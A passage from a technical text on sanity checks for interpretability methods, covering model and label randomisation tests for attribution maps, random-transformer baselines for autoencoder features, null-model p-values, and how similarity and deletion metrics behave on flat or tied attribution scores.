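In a variant, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. In the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network can do this only by memorising them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The researcher then compares this network's attribution maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

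A method fails if its maps barely change. Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. On an X-ray used to estimate bone age, its maps for a trained network and a completely random one were almost identical. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar images.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the similarity measure. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they took absolute values, the maps stayed similar. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so large input values tend to get large scores whatever the gradient is. Suppose three pixels have values of 9, 3 and 1:

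| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained gradient | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Trained score | 4.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Random gradient | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Random score | −2.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −1 with signs and +1 with absolute values.

Scores that fail the test don't reveal what the network has learned about the input, so they can't help anyone debug the network. A pass shows only that the scores depend on the weights or the training labels, and they could still be wrong.

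### The parameter test on text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with a BERT model that classifies film reviews. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by $x - x'$. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero for both versions. In an image classifier, the multiplication had roughly doubled the similarity as measured by SSIM, a metric for comparing images.

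They explain the difference by how text scores are calculated. A token's score is a sum over all the entries of its embedding. These entries have no visible pattern, such as an object's outline, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel. The choice of measure probably matters too, because in their image experiment the signed rank correlation also fell to about zero after they randomised the last layer. The text results come from very few examples, with a further check on ten.

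### Objections to the parameter test

A trained network and a random one can have similar saliency maps because the task is too simple. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map highlights it, but a map from a random network that responds to any pen stroke may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so it passed the randomisation test.

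Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful method must depend on the model. They conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, since both methods they tried passed it on their tasks. Their evidence is a set of example images, without similarity scores. It refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights on every task. The original failure still matters to someone using the digit classifier, because they can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

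Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test can favour worse methods. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did poorly on it, yet they predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than gradient methods did. One reason is that noise can pass the test, since a method that assigned random scores would produce a new map every time and so appear highly sensitive to the weights.

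Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no later layer can respond to it, and its score should stay at zero. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Transformers have a skip connection around every block, so randomising only one layer is likely to cause the same problem. Measuring how much the output changed would show how much change to expect in the map. Another option is to start from the bottom. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers in both directions, and its maps lost their structure after the first randomised layer each time.

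### Interpretable features in random transformers

Random transformers can also produce features that look meaningful. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature from the texts that activate it, then score how well the description identifies which tokens activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

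One study compared each trained model with its original random initialisation and with two versions whose weights were redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings. In the largest model, the description scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, but among the smaller models the random networks scored lower. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

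A random network still receives the same vector every time a given word appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "Tower" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The researchers argue that a high average description score can't show that autoencoders have found anything of interest in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

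Other feature scores do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in single dimensions or small groups of them, and ran the same search on one random version of each model. The trained and random versions scored 0.801 and 0.608 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B. The random versions score above the chance level of 0.5 because similarities between word embeddings partly survive random layers.

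### The dead salmon and null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and so found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a BERT model whose weights are all random.

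The experiment averaged the model's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then extracted the main directions of variation in each layer. Several of these directions correlated at $p < 0.05$ with whether the review was positive. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 reaches this threshold. Out of 120 directions unrelated to sentiment, about six would reach it by chance. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple comparisons and states that the correlations would probably not survive one.

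Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve every case, because a random network can carry real information from its input. The paper therefore recommends comparing results with a null model, which keeps the network's architecture but removes the mechanism under study. The options include:

- randomising all the weights, or those of one block
- rotating the activations at random
- using a partly trained checkpoint
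- shuffling the labels.

Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the result for the trained model, such as the correlation between attribution scores and measured effects. The researcher repeats the analysis on $B$ null models and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results} \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted review sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already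 in the word embeddings and the test measures what training the network adds.

A null model can also specify where peaks would fall by chance. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which examines claims about where language models plan a rhyme, six of seven peaks were at the final token of prompts with 20 to 32 positions. The probability of this would be 0.00000004 if every position were equally likely, but that assumption overstates the evidence because the final position is special in any model that computes its logits there. The random-weight control provides stronger evidence, since three randomly initialised models and three with shuffled weights showed no peak for the target word.

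Null models don't help when several explanations fit the trained model equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity. Underspecification means that the data are insufficient to distinguish between explanations, and the paper associates it mainly with attribution, probes and autoencoders. Overdetermination means that pathways are redundant, and it mainly affects ablation and circuit searches.

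Flat scores can result from underspecification or overdetermination. Integrated gradients gives equal scores for the OR, AND and average rules, so the scores don't identify the rule. The zeros from ablating redundant heads one at a time reflect overdetermination. The paper's example is an OR rule with two nodes, $A$ and $B$, that both copy an input $X$. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only $B$, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Intervening on the nodes distinguishes the two circuits. Setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, which the circuit with only $B$ can't explain. The same intervention on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$.

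### Similarity measures on flat maps

The usual version of the parameter test breaks down on flat maps. Rank correlation divides by the spread of the ranks, which is zero when all the scores are equal, so the result is undefined. If the scores are nearly equal, tiny differences determine the order. The maps below divide a logit of 8 among five tokens:

| Trained model | Randomised model | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity |
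|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | undefined | 1 |
| 1.58, 1.59, 1.60, 1.61, 1.62 | 1.62, 1.61, 1.60, 1.59, 1.58 | −1 | 0.9998 |
| 1.58, 1.59, 1.60, 1.61, 1.62 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 7 | 1 | 0.51 |

The method in the second row easily passes the rank correlation test, even though both its maps are flat. The method in the third row fails the test, although randomisation has turned its flat map into a peaked one.

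SSIM has the opposite bias. It multiplies a fraction that compares the means of two maps by one that compares how their scores vary. The first fraction is 1 when the means are equal, which leaves

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c + 2\,\text{cov}(a, b)}{c + \text{var}(a) + \text{var}(b)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two maps and $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are constant, this is $c/c$, so SSIM is 1 and the maps count as identical. Nearly flat maps behave similarly. On a scale from 0 to 1, $c$ is usually 0.0009. Two unrelated maps with equal means and standard deviations of 0.01 then have an SSIM of 0.82, compared with 0.01 if the standard deviations are 0.2.

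### Comparing the spread of scores

A more useful comparison for a flat map is whether its scores are unusually close together. One measure of spread is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean absolute size:

$$T = \frac{\text{sd}(a)}{\text{mean}\,|a|}$$

$T$ is 0.009 for the scores from 1.58 to 1.62 and 1.69 for the peaked map in the last row. Rescaling all the scores doesn't change $T$, which matters because a random model's outputs may respond much less to a patch. For a single pair of prompts, recoveries and raw effects therefore have the same $T$. If all the scores are zero, $T$ is undefined, and the researcher must report that result separately.

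The researcher can calculate $T$ for the trained model and for 100 randomised ones, using the same prompts, output measure and attribution method. To test whether the trained map is unusually flat, the $p$-value formula should count random maps with a spread as small as the trained one's or smaller. If there are three, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or 0.04. The possible outcomes suggest different explanations:

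| Trained map | Randomised maps | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Equally flat | Architecture, experimental design, output measure or attribution method |
| Flat | Uneven | Equal contributions, redundancy or saturation that arose in training |
| Slightly uneven | Flatter | Small learned differences, which need testing with interventions |

Patching the only position that differs always gives full recovery, and this result belongs in the first row. A map in that row can still be accurate, as with the zeros at "The" in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

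A trained model may produce an unusually flat map even when its tokens contribute unequally, because training may have saturated an attention head, which exact patching would reveal. A newly initialised head could give nearly equal gradient scores for a different reason, since it often spreads its attention almost evenly. Redrawing weights with the trained mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did, at least rules out differences in the overall size of the weights. Repeating the control with the trained embeddings left in place shows how much of the spread in scores comes from the word vectors.

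### Deletion and insertion with tied scores

Randomised controls test whether attribution scores depend on the model, while faithfulness tests check whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input changes. Deletion tests remove tokens in order from highest score to lowest, and insertion tests add them to an empty text in the same order. Sufficiency, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, measures how well the output is preserved when only the highest-scoring tokens remain.

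When tokens have equal scores, the order in which they are deleted depends on the software's tie-breaking rule. Suppose all five tokens of "The Eiffel Tower is in" score 1.6, and the model stops giving the answer once "Eiffel" is deleted. The deletion score is the share of the five steps after which the answer is missing. If ties are broken from left to right, "Eiffel" is deleted second and the score is 0.8. If they are broken from right to left, it is deleted fourth and the score is 0.4. Averaging over random orders gives 0.6 and removes the dependence on the tie-breaking rule.

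A flat map can't beat a random order on average, even when it is correct. If each token adds 1.6 to the logit, every deletion order produces the same straight line. A result no better than random therefore means either that the ranking is uninformative or that the tokens contribute equally. A good result shows that the ranking finds influential tokens for the removal method used.

Nearly tied scores have a similar disadvantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) suggests that small amounts of noise changed the order of tokens in the diffuse maps of its own method, Grad-ELLM. The paper compares Grad-ELLM using ordinary attention weights with a version using modified weights that spread the scores more widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the diffuse version did worse, with a deletion score of 0.269 against 0.284 (higher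 is better) and an insertion score of 0.175 against 0.158 (lower is better). In Mistral-7B it did slightly better on both, so the explanation fits only one of the two models.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

Soft tests avoid a strict order by keeping each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, $s_i$, and setting it to zero otherwise. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's predictions for the original and altered texts, and $D_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Soft sufficiency is

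$$\frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D)}{D_0}$$

Soft comprehensiveness removes each token with probability $s_i$ and is $D/D_0$. Both depend on the average size of the scores, because a map with high scores everywhere keeps most of the text in one test and removes most of it in the other. Huang and Chan measured this effect on film reviews with Llama:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
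|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores beat integrated gradients on sufficiency, probably because they kept more than four times as many words. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

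$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve. Random scores then came last of nine methods on average sufficiency in both Llama and Mistral. The correction worked less well for comprehensiveness, where random scores still beat three of the other methods on average in one model and two in the other. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness in both models, but Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each dataset and model using results on the same measures.

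With this correction, all constant maps with scores strictly between 0 and 1 get the same result. If every token scores 0.8 and the target is 0.3, $\alpha$ is about 5.4 and every score becomes 0.3. A constant map at 0.2 also becomes 0.3. In both cases the test removes tokens uniformly at random, so the result is a natural reference for judging whether a nearly flat map contains useful differences.

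Low targets can exaggerate those differences. Scores of 0.90 and 0.88 become 0.12 and 0.08 at a target of 0.1, so a 2% gap grows to more than 50%. If the original gap was noise, the test now treats one token as considerably more important than the other. A map of exact zeros can't be tested this way because every positive power of zero is zero.
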